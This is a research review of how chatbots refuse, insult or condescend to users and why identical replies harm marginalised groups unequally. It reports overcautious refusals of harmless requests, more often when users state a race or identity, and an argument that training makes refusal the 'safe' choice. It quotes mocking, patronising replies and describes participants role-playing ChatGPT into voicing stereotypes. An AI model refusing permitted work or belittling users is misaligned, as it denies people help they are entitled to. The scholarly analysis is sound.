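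A second test would use the model's own probabilities and need no workers or classifier. Researchers could take a stock insult such as "You're a troll" and calculate the probability that DialoGPT assigns to it after each of the 14,585 posts. If the average were 0.0010 after posts about working from home and 0.0011 after posts about BLM, the insult would be a default that hardly depends on the topic. If the averages were 0.0002 and 0.0020, something in the BLM posts would be making the insult more likely. Repeating the calculation without the hashtags would show whether the hashtag alone had that effect. This test covers only the insults that researchers think to try, so the workers' judgements would still be needed.

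## Stock refusals and condescension in present assistants

Developers train current assistants not to insult people and to decline requests that could cause harm. Training them to decline gives them a new stock reply, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", which is as generic as "I don't know". This reply is sometimes the right answer, unlike "Nice try, kiddo", so whether it does harm depends on how the assistant words it and who receives it.

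### Why refusing is the safe choice

An insult does badly in preference training because raters mark it down. A refusal does better, since an unnecessary refusal looks like a much smaller mistake than helping with a crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, help with a harmful request costs 20, and a refusal earns 0. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, the average reward for answering is

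(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p

This is positive only while p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. A request with a 3% chance of being harmful gets an answer, and one with a 6% chance gets a refusal, although 94 in 100 such requests are harmless. No model does this calculation explicitly, but training on such ratings would push it towards the same behaviour. Anything that makes a message look slightly riskier, perhaps including a remark about who the user is, could then turn an answer into a refusal.

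Preference training also narrows the wording of refusals, in some models to little more than one sentence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of those unexplained refusals, 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." When the user seemed upset, the model sometimes added a sympathetic clause before the same sentence.

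### How assistants word a refusal

In 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models, the newest from early that year. They ran four of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 16 setups in total. The prompts came from a safety test and a collection of real chats, and covered 14 kinds of harm. The models declined in 77% of cases and complied at least partly in 21%. In most of the remaining cases, the company's filter blocked the request before the model could reply.

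The researchers classified the refusals using ideas from the study of politeness, where "face" means the self-image that a person wants others to respect. Refusals threaten face, so people usually soften them with an apology, a hedge ("I'm not sure I can") or an explanation. The assistants did little of this. They refused explicitly 90% of the time, and the researchers found no hedges. More often, the assistants offered to help with something else (55% of refusals) or provided an alternative straight away (39%).

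The reason a model gives for refusing also affects who seems to be at fault. "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that" presents the refusal as the company's decision, while "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical" presents the request as wrong. Of the refusals, 70% gave moral or legal reasons like the second, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% claimed that the model was unable to do the task.

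Li, Wang and colleagues argue that refusing for moral reasons blames the user. That is fair for some of these replies, but their category is broad enough to include "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone", which is an objection to the content and doesn't mention the user. What they call negative stance, where the reply explicitly describes the request or the intention behind it as wrong, is a better measure of blame. The table gives the share of each model's refusals with negative stance and with other features.

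| Model | Gave no reason | Apologised | Called the request wrong | Showed empathy or concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 35% |
| Grok 4.20 | 10% | 25% | 78% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 20% |

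The most generic refusals were the least judgemental. GPT-4o's refusals were repetitive but hardly ever included criticism of the request, whereas GPT-5.3's usually included a reason, which was usually a criticism. Correcting the film-subtitle model's blandness likewise made its replies more specific but no kinder. Apologies also became less common, appearing in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 but in 4% or fewer of refusals by those from early 2026.

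Models adjusted their tone to the kind of harm, though not always well. Replies about suicide and self-harm had the most empathy and the least criticism, but about 40% of the refusals still called the request or its intention wrong. That rate is high given that these users may already be ashamed, and British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards them. The 40% figure comes from only 15 prompts, although the 16 models gave more than 200 refusals to them.

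Empathy appeared in 23% of refusals about sex crimes but only 8% of those about hate. When a user asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged anyone with thoughts of harming others to see a mental health professional. The researchers counted this as empathy, but argue that it also treats the user as ill and may provoke them. This criticism seems a little harsh, since some people who send such messages do need help.

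GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and its labels for negative stance matched human labels in 91% of a sample of 77 refusals. It was less reliable at spotting suggestions that the user do something morally better instead. A second model, used as a check, found only 6 of the 20 such suggestions that people had identified.

The study used harmful prompts, so it cannot show how assistants treat innocent users. The researchers also did not ask anyone how the refusals felt. However, one of the examples they used to instruct GPT-5.5 shows an older model treating a legitimate request the same way. Someone asked for a tweet arguing that abortion should be legal and safe, in a message that began "Every mama gotta have the say on her own bod!" Llama 2 said it understood the user's passion, declined, and reminded them how to approach the topic. Finding out whether some people get such replies more often than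 others would require an experiment that varies the user and keeps the request the same.

### Condescension towards particular users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. Of the questions, 1,000 came from science exams and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Three models from 2023 and 2024 answered each question with each biography and without any.

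Claude 3 Opus failed to choose an answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no user biography. Researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. If the 43.74% rate was similar for less educated non-native speakers, about 5% of their questions received a condescending reply.

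Some replies were gentle but belittling. Claude told one user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Other replies openly imitated the user, as in "I tink da monkey gonna learn". One began with a stage direction, "*speaks in simple, broken English*", which suggests the model may have taken the biography as a character to play. Even if it did, the mockery is just as insulting to a user who has described their own life. The researchers counted any reply without a chosen answer as a refusal, so these imitations are part of the 11%.

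Claude also withheld answers on particular topics from less educated users from Iran or Russia, including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs and the 9/11 attacks. It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that preference training may discourage a model from answering when an answer seems to risk misleading the user. In the invented sum above, the biography would raise the apparent risk of answering.

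The other two models did not behave this way. GPT-4 refused less educated non-native speakers 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.19% for users without a biography. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 1.83% and 1.95%. The evidence for frequent mocking refusals therefore comes from one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. However, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA to less educated users and to non-native speakers.

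Researchers have found condescension in other models when users wrote in dialect without stating their identity. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, describe an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Native speakers of ten varieties of English, including Jamaican, Nigerian and African American English, rated replies to messages in their own variety. They rated replies to the less prestigious varieties as more stereotyping, demeaning and condescending than replies to standard American or British English.

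Tests on newer models mostly concern disability, and they point to a milder problem. For *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026), Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues asked five models with publicly available weights 500 questions in ten academic subjects, many at graduate level. They asked each question once on its own and 26 times with a disability mentioned first, for example "I am blind and use a screen reader". One model then explained the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, with metaphors such as an "invisible medium" and left out nearly all the mathematics, though a screen reader can read properly formatted equations aloud.

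Across all the questions, their score for lost technical content averaged 0.340 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their score for a more patronising tone averaged 0.062. Both scores are hard to interpret because most of their components count losses and ignore gains. Suppose two answers to the same question contain 10 and 8 pieces of notation per 100 words by chance. If the user who mentioned a disability gets the lower count, the loss is 0.2, but if the other user gets it, the loss is recorded as 0 rather than −0.2. The average of the two cases is 0.1, even though mentioning the disability made no difference.

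Two of their other results avoid this problem. The reading level of the answers, which could move in either direction, fell by an average of 0.86 school grades after the user mentioned a disability (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.21). The shift towards a patronising tone was 0.029 larger for autism, ADHD and dyslexia than for sensory and physical disabilities. But some messages about cognitive disabilities included a preference for plain language, so those users wanted simpler wording.

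*AccessEval* (2025) also reports a more negative tone when a question mentions disability, including in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When a mention of disability was added to a question, Claude's reply scored lower in 56% of cases, and GPT-4o's in 57%, on a measure of how respectfully a text describes people. About half the replies would score lower by chance if the mention made no difference, so the effect is modest. Automatic measures of tone may also give a respectful reply a lower score because it contains words such as "disabled".

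### Refusing people who state who they are

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether models respond to a stated identity or to the way a person writes. The study collected over 24,000 replies from two models with publicly available weights, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. For each reply, the model had to write one sentence in response to the opening words of a Wikipedia sentence about gender, race, religion or politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion".

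In three versions the user stated an identity in standard English, for example "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." The other three had no biography and put the instruction in African American English, in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or in standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rates, over 2,201 prompts in each version, were:

| Identity stated | Language of the instruction | Refused |
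|---|---|---|
| Black | Standard English | 28.9% |
| White | Standard English | 20.7% |
| Singaporean | Standard English | 18.8% |
| None | African American English | 5.4% |
| None | Standard English | 4.5% |
| None | Singlish | 0.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is the clearest sign of unfairness. The prompts differed by a single word, but the user who said he was Black received 182 more refusals than the user who said he was White.

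Very few of these replies were refusals in the usual sense. Of the 1,743 that Haq and Saldías counted, 97.8% were requests for clarification, such as "provide the full prompt". It is reasonable to ask for the rest of an unfinished sentence, but every user's sentence was equally unfinished. The Black user therefore had to explain himself more often before getting the same help. The other 38 replies were statements that the model could not or would not answer. The White biography received 15 of them, the most of any version.

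Writing in dialect cut refusals to near zero compared with the biographies, a result Haq and Saldías emphasise, but most of the reduction came from leaving out the biography. The fairer comparison is with the version in standard English without a biography. Only Singlish had a clearly lower refusal rate than that version. The rate for African American English was higher by less than a percentage point, which could be chance.

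Even a White biography raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 20.7%. Some of this increase may have nothing to do with race, because the biographies also added a job and the words "I need help with this", which could easily have made Gemma respond as if it needed a longer request. A version that mentioned only the job would separate this effect from the effect of stating a race. The comparison between the Black and White biographies avoids this problem because they were otherwise identical.

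Other studies also find that the effect of a stated identity depends heavily on the model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 models on harmless tasks, such as judging whether a text was polite. When the prompt included a social identity, the models wrongly refused 14.68% of the time on average. With a Black identity, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. The Llama models refused 41.49% of the time with a White identity, so they seem to have reacted to any mention of race, not just to mentions of marginalised groups. The identities had less effect on later versions of the models.

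*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked several models to complete a questionnaire about abortion stigma as invented personas. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, for about 9% of the personas in each of three runs. It was much more likely to refuse for personas who were young, religious, less educated or not White. One of its stock refusals was "I cannot create content that promotes or condones abortion", which had little to do with filling in a questionnaire. Some of the refusals concerned minors, so the persona's age may explain part of the pattern.

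In these two studies, the identity belonged to a persona in the prompt, not necessarily to the user. Goel and colleagues found, using posts about suicidal thoughts, that newer models do not always refuse more when users state their identity.

Many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to later conversations, so a background mentioned once can affect answers for months. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested how user profiles of this kind affect models' answers to questions about understanding emotions. Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of 15 models, almost always for the worse. Several of the stronger models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers.

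### When only the user's writing differs

When users don't state their identity, the usual problem is a worse answer rather than a refusal. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked. A program based on linguists' records rewrote the questions in five varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, which gave 720 prompts.

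Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. It also gave more unsure responses to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English. Much of the problem came from questions that left out the verb "to be", such as "This jacket machine washable?", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. Rufus answered 25 of 36 such questions wrongly (69%), usually by searching for other products. When the verb was present, it answered 6 of 108 wrongly (6%). These prompts seem to be variants of about six questions, so the percentages are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

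When an assistant answers a shopper's question with a list of other jackets, the reply is generic but not insulting, and the assistant probably failed to parse the question. The shopper still leaves without an answer, and the shoppers most affected already face discrimination because of how they speak.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a smaller difference among 34 newer open-weight models. They had a language model translate real Chinese writing-help requests into English at several levels of fluency. They then scored the prompts from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and organisation. Each extra point on one quality raised the answer's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. At that rate, moving a prompt from 1 to 4 on one quality would raise the answer's rating by 0.12 to 0.42 points.

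The models corrected the users' spelling and grammar but reproduced their weaker vocabulary and organisation. This defeats the purpose for someone who uses an assistant because they find English difficult. Another model rated the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

In Haq and Saldías's experiment, dialect also affected how negatively the replies portrayed their subjects. A classifier estimated this on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. When users stated their identity, replies were less negative than those to the White user, by 0.005 for the Black user and 0.008 for the Singaporean user. When users wrote in dialect, replies were more negative than those to standard English, by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish.

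These differences are tiny, and the negativity was about the subject of the sentence, not the user. One prompt was about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman who went to prison for misusing campaign funds. Gemma mentioned Jackson's "legal troubles" and resignation to the user who said he was Black. It added that Jackson had served time in prison when it replied to the user who wrote in African American English. The second reply is more negative but also more informative. The fairness problem is that people asking the same question got different facts, and it is not obvious which user was worse off.

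Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real people's writing instead of invented dialect. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and placed each one before questions about medicine, law, state benefits, politics and salaries. The answer was supposed to be the same whoever asked. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B then answered yes or no, or named a salary.

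Both models' answers often changed with the user's ethnicity, gender or age. In the medical test, Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on a little under half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This figure overstates how often answers would differ in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and uncertain answers change more easily.

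The changes did not consistently favour one group. Both models tended to advise non-White users, except those of mixed ethnicity, to see a doctor more often than White users with the same symptoms. Both recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users, but Llama 3 recommended higher ones to women than to men. The average difference in salary was never much more than $400. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a state benefit, although the rules did not depend on gender.

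The paper's title attributes these changes to how people talk, but the topic may matter as much. Many of the conversations came from sessions in which people had agreed to discuss their values or something controversial, and some people may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues show how a real conversation can affect the next answer, but they acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of dialect, topic and explicit statements of identity.

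### Why the findings differ

These experiments can seem to contradict each other, partly because they measured different things. The table separates hostile or condescending wording from the help and information that users received.

| Study | What revealed the user's identity | Hostile or condescending wording | Access and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | A biography | Frequent in refusals by Claude 3 Opus, rare in the other models | More refusals by Claude 3 Opus, lower accuracy in all three models |
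| Upadhyay and colleagues | A stated disability | A small shift in tone | Simpler and probably less technical answers |
| Haq and Saldías | A biography or a dialect | Not measured towards the user | More requests for clarification after a biography |
| Harvey and colleagues | A dialect | Not measured in Rufus | More wrong and unsure answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Less fluent English | Not measured | Slightly worse answers |
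| Kearney and colleagues | A real earlier conversation | Not measured | Different answers to the same question |

A model probably responds differently to a stated identity than to one implied by dialect. The word "Black" occurs in many of the conversations that developers use to teach caution, so a model may become more careful when it sees the word, even in a harmless request. A dialect feature such as a missing "is" has no such association, but it makes the sentence less like most of the text the model learned from, so the model is more likely to misunderstand it. If so, stating an identity would tend to bring refusals and vaguer answers, while writing in dialect would tend to bring mistakes. But Fleisig's raters found condescension in replies to dialect alone, so misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation.

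Invented users may also exaggerate the problem. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, most of them written by a language model, contained stereotypes. The differences between countries were much smaller with biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, but these users were also highly educated, so it is unclear which change mattered. Invented dialect has the same weakness. Haq and Saldías used a single sentence for each dialect, and the one for African American English included the garbled phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". Gemma's response to that sentence may be a poor guide to how it would respond to someone who speaks the dialect.

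Harvey and colleagues examined a set of tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had paired with standard English versions. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the standard English version. A model that answers the original more harshly may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

The tasks also allowed different failures. Half a sentence from Wikipedia gives a model much more reason to ask for clarification than a multiple-choice question does. Rufus could search for other products because it is a shop assistant. Kearney and colleagues allowed only a yes, a no or a number, so the answers could not be condescending.

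The models come from different companies and years. Under identical conditions, Claude 3 Opus mocked users in 2024 but GPT-4 did not. Gemma and Qwen were also compared under identical conditions in 2026, and only Gemma asked for clarification. Training evidently matters at least as much as the user's identity, and a result for one assistant is weak evidence about another.

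## What such replies do to people already targeted by abuse

Sheng and colleagues counted DialoGPT's insults but did not study how anyone reacted to them. Any evidence that the same reply harms some people more than others therefore has to come from other research.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some groups receive more abuse online than others.
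2. Listeners already give members of these groups less credit for what they say.
3. A personal attack lowers someone's credibility even when listeners recognise it as a fallacy.
4. Therefore, insults at an equal rate do unequal damage.

Whether a model's insult does more harm to people who have already been abused depends on how the harm from insults adds up, not just on how much abuse they have received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total harm grows with the square of the number of insults. An eleventh insult then adds 11² − 10² = 21 units of harm, while a second adds only 2² − 1² = 3. But people may also get used to insults. If total harm grows only with the square root of the number, the eleventh insult adds about 0.15 units and the second about 0.41, so a model's insult would do more harm to people who had received little abuse before.

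The same loss of credibility can harm some speakers more than others. Suppose listeners think one speaker is 80% likely to be right and another is 55% likely, and an insult lowers each figure by 10 percentage points. Only the second speaker falls below 50%, where listeners think a speaker is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Which groups receive more abuse

In a nationally representative survey, 56% of adults said they had experienced hate or harassment online at some point in their lives. The polling company YouGov conducted the survey for *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), a report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hatred. According to The Jerusalem Post (2024), YouGov questioned 2,479 adults in January and February 2024, with a margin of error of 2 points.

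ADL found the highest rates among transgender adults (63%), LGBTQ+ adults (49%) and Muslim adults (47%). Two of these are lower than the 56% for all adults, so the group figures must cover less than a lifetime, probably the previous year. They are also less precise than the overall figure. If 100 transgender people answered, for example, the margin of error on the 63% would be about 9 points.

An earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *The State of Online Harassment* (2021), found that about four in ten American adults had experienced online harassment. Half of these people thought their politics was the reason. Much online abuse therefore seems to its targets to have little to do with belonging to a marginalised group. Even among Jewish adults who had experienced harassment, only 34% told ADL that someone had targeted them for their religion in the past year.

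Some surveys measure the abuse people see instead of the abuse they receive. The figure in Eurostat's *54% of young people encountered hostile messages online* (2026) covers hostility that may have been directed at somebody else, so it does not show how many young people were targeted themselves.

Groups may also differ in how much time they spend where harassment occurs. Sidoti (2026), in *LGBTQ Americans Stand Out for Being Part of Online Communities*, reports that LGBTQ adults in the United States are more likely than others to join online communities. This might explain part of their higher rate of harassment, but it does not weaken the argument, which depends on how much abuse people have received, not why they received it.

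These figures support the premise well for transgender people and fairly well for LGBTQ+ people and Muslims in the United States. None of them is for women or Black Americans, the groups most directly connected with the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter posts that Sheng and colleagues studied.

### Who gets believed

In *When Logic Meets Politics*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1993) distinguishes normative credibility, which is being worthy of belief, from rhetorical credibility, which is being believed. Normative credibility depends on a person's honesty and competence. Govier argues that white, male, well-dressed and unemotional speakers tend to have more rhetorical credibility, and she calls speakers without these advantages "rhetorically disadvantaged".

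One of her examples, based on a real case, is a woman in her early seventies who hikes, skis and volunteers. She tells her doctor that a lingering flu has exhausted her. The doctor treats this as an old person's grumble and advises her to watch less television and be more active. Like a generic reply from a model, the advice would have suited many patients but ignored what this one had said.

Govier's examples illustrate the problem but do not measure it. For measurements, *Ad Hominem Fallacies and Epistemic Credibility* (Yap, 2015) cites experiments on hiring. Academic psychologists generally rated the same CV more highly when it carried a man's name than a woman's. Employers were much more likely to call back applicants with traditionally white names than equally qualified applicants with traditionally African American ones. Hiring someone differs from believing them, but both involve judging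 competence, so the experiments give the premise reasonable support.

### How a recognised fallacy can still do damage

Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make an insult seem effective even to a listener who knows it is irrelevant. Her later chapter develops the point with an example from a study of fallacies, in which Bill, quarrelling with his partner Sue, says she is a "typical woman" who cannot reason.

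Sue is a woman, so she cannot answer by showing that the description does not apply to her. She would have to refute the stereotype, which is hardly possible in one conversation. If she gets angry, listeners may take her anger as confirmation, so she has to stay calmer than Bill to receive the same hearing. An apology from Bill would not fully repair the damage, because everyone present is now thinking about Sue's gender.

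Yap describes two ways the insult can harm Sue. It can activate a bias in other listeners, who then give her less credit. It can also affect Sue herself through stereotype threat, in which people perform worse when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. Later, larger studies have had trouble reproducing stereotype threat, so this part of the argument is weaker than it seemed in 2015.

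Both routes depend on a stereotype, so the argument is hard to apply to generic insults. Sue had earlier called Bill a "simpleton". Yap accepts that this might damage his credibility, but she does not count it as the same kind of injustice because it draws on no prejudice against men. "You're a troll" is more like "simpleton" than "typical woman". Generic insults fall outside Yap's strongest case because they could be said to anyone.

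A generic insult can fit a stereotype without mentioning it. "Do you even know what you're saying?" questions the other person's competence. A man may hear only rudeness, while a woman who has often met the assumption that women reason badly may hear it again. Yap also argues that dismissals erode confidence more when someone has experienced many of them. She supports this with philosophical argument, not measurement.

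A chatbot's insult also needs an audience to lower the user's standing with other people. Grok's replies on X have one, but most conversations with assistants are private. Even in public, the attack may backfire, because people who see a chatbot call someone a troll may think less of the chatbot. Yap discusses a survey of lawyers in Kansas about tactics for making opponents less credible. References to gender made up 15% of the tactics that women reported and none of those that men reported. But the survey could not measure whether the tactics worked, and Yap notes that some may have damaged the attacker more than the target.

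### The same errors, different reactions

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) is the closest experimental test of unequal burden, though it used mistakes rather than insults. The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology and told them they were evaluating a new voice assistant. A researcher on the video call was actually choosing the answers and playing them in a synthetic voice.

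Each participant made 14 requests, including three to warm up. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive either five wrong answers or one. The higher error rate, 35.7%, was based on an earlier finding that commercial systems misheard 35% of Black speakers' words and 19% of white speakers'. The rate of misheard words is not quite equivalent to the rate of wrong answers, since an assistant can mishear a word and still do what the user wanted.

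Three of the five wrong answers were generic replies, such as "I didn't understand what you said". In the other two, the assistant played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. None of the answers was hostile. Although the experiment focuses on speech recognition, it therefore shows how people react to unhelpful default replies.

In questionnaires completed afterwards, Black participants who had received more errors reported being more self-conscious, feeling less positive, and having lower self-esteem. They also reported lower collective self-esteem, which is how people value the social groups they belong to. White participants reacted much less. Their personal self-esteem also seemed to suffer, but significantly less than that of Black participants.

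The average ratings of the assistant show the pattern:

| Participants | One error | Five errors |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.30 | 4.46 |
| White | 4.77 | 5.06 |

More errors lowered the rating by 0.84 points among Black participants and raised it by 0.29 among white participants, although the rise could easily be due to chance. The effects differ by 1.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8, calculated from the published standard deviations and assuming 27 people in each of the four groups.

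This is good evidence that identical errors affected the two groups differently, but the size of the difference is much less certain. With 27 people in a group, an experiment can reliably detect a difference between effects only if it is about one standard deviation or larger, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The questionnaires recorded only immediate reactions, so they cannot show how long the effects lasted.

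Wenzel et al. explain the results by describing the errors as microaggressions, which are small, often unintentional everyday slights against members of a group. Black Americans often find that white people misunderstand them or ask them to repeat themselves, and an assistant's "I didn't understand" may remind them of those experiences. But the main questionnaires did not measure whether participants connected the errors with race. Black participants may also have been more tired of such errors because real assistants had misheard them more often. Either way, the burden would be unequal, because past experience would make the same reply harder to take.

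The idea of microaggressions is disputed. In 2017 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued that researchers had not defined them clearly, relied too heavily on people's own reports, and had not shown that they damage mental health. He suggested that people prone to distress might notice more slights. In a 2020 reply, Monnica Williams defended the definition and cited evidence that a general tendency towards negative emotion does not fully account for the link between microaggressions and poor mental health.

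Part of Lilienfeld's criticism does not apply to Wenzel et al., because random assignment made people prone to distress as likely to receive one error as five. The criticism of self-reports still applies, because all the outcomes came from questionnaires. But the finding that the groups reacted differently does not depend on calling the errors microaggressions.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked African American users to keep diaries about errors in speech recognition. Users felt the technology was not designed for them and that they had to change how they spoke to make it work. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) suggests that people may blame themselves for such failures even when they can see that something else is the cause.

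For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh, most of whom identified with more than one language or culture. From these interviews, the researchers described six kinds of harm that result from a voice assistant's poor service. One participant drew the harms she had experienced as red sparks bursting out of the assistant. The researchers recruited only people with negative experiences, so the interviews show what the harm can be like but not how common it is.

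### Drawing out insults against one's own group

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied reactions to openly prejudiced replies. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. *Jibangdae* is a common derogatory word for these universities, and their students and graduates are stereotyped as less able.

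For 45 minutes, each participant tried to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express this stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Often they told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, such as a job interviewer. In other cases, the chatbot agreed with a prejudiced remark. When one participant suggested that only people from Seoul's universities understood certain things, ChatGPT said it had to admit this was true.

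Participants answered the same questionnaires before and after the task. The effect sizes below are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Measure | Direction of change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Up | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotion | Up | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Up | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Down | 0.47 | 0.049 |
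| Personal self-esteem | Down | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotion | Down | 0.08 | 0.708 |

Distress, negative emotion and awareness of stigma clearly rose. The fall in collective self-esteem is less convincing, because with six measures there is a fair chance that one will reach a p-value of 0.049 by luck. A study of 20 people could also easily miss a modest fall in personal self-esteem, which Kim and colleagues describe as unchanged.

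The study had no control group, so the chatbot's replies may not have caused all of these changes. The task itself was tiring, and many participants used painful memories to write their prompts. One man never got a prejudiced reply but still felt ashamed of trying to make the chatbot treat him as inferior. A control group could have done the same task with a stereotype about a group they did not belong to. Recruitment also affects the results in opposite directions, because the researchers wanted people whom the stereotype had upset but excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma.

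All the participants belonged to the stigmatised group, so the study cannot show whether others would have been less upset. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. However, those ratings reflect how people judged the conversations, and someone can judge a conversation harmful without being harmed by it.

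Although the task was partly unpleasant, participants took pride in successful attempts and felt they were helping to protect others. Many felt relieved when the chatbot defended people like them. But one participant complained that hearing the same safe answer repeatedly felt "hypocritical", since the chatbot had many ways to discriminate and should have had as many reasons not to. A generic defence of a group can therefore seem insincere even when its content is kind.

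### Whether a machine's insult hurts less

It is reasonable to expect an insult from a machine to hurt less than one from a person, because the machine does not know the user and feels no contempt, and in a private conversation nobody else sees the humiliation. Many people treat assistants as things. Wenzel and Kaufman cite an analysis of customer reviews in which more than half of reviewers referred to Amazon's Echo speaker as an object. They also cite a study in which users gradually stopped thinking of their assistant as a person when it failed to meet their expectations.

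People apply social habits to computers that they know are not conscious. For instance, they are polite to voice assistants and judge the personality of a synthetic voice. The Black participants in Wenzel et al.'s experiment felt worse after mistakes by what they believed was a machine.

Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study found prejudice from a chatbot especially hard to dismiss. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". She thought the chatbot had learned what people secretly believed and was now repeating it to her. An insult from a model can seem like the opinion of everyone whose writing it learned from, rather than of one person.

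DialoGPT may call someone a troll because the phrase fits almost any message, so the insult is not evidence of what most people think of that person. A user who receives it has no easy way of knowing this. None of these studies compared the same insult from a person and from a machine, so it is unclear which has the stronger effect.

### Avoiding chatbots, and having nowhere else to go

People who expect bad treatment may stop using a service. For *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people, 60 of whom were LGBTQ+, whether they had used chatbots in 15 situations involving relationships, mental health, or gender and sexual health. The survey ran in August and September 2026. The table gives the estimated difference in use between LGBTQ+ respondents and the others.

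| Situations | Difference in percentage points | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | −8.5 | −18.6 to 0.5 |
| Relationships | −10.0 | −21.7 to −0.4 |
| Mental health | −10.0 | −22.8 to 2.1 |
| Gender and sexual health | −5.4 | −14.3 to 2.0 |

LGBTQ+ respondents probably used chatbots less for these purposes, but the comparison group had only 13 people. The respondents also came from an online survey platform and lived in 17 countries, so they do not represent LGBTQ+ people in general.

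Hobbs and colleagues identify only two participants who gave the model's social bias as a reason for avoiding it, which offers little support for the idea that hostile replies had driven participants away. More people mentioned privacy, wrong answers, or a preference for talking to a person. One transgender man worried that a chatbot might be helping the government to track transgender people. Four participants thought the advice would be generic. These were answers to open questions, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

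Some participants went to chatbots to escape prejudice. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area said she would be more comfortable asking a chatbot about being non-binary than asking someone who might be biased. Others could not afford a therapist or had not told anyone about their sexuality. Of the LGBTQ+ respondents, 60% felt positive about using chatbots and 20% felt negative, but only a third of transgender respondents felt positive.

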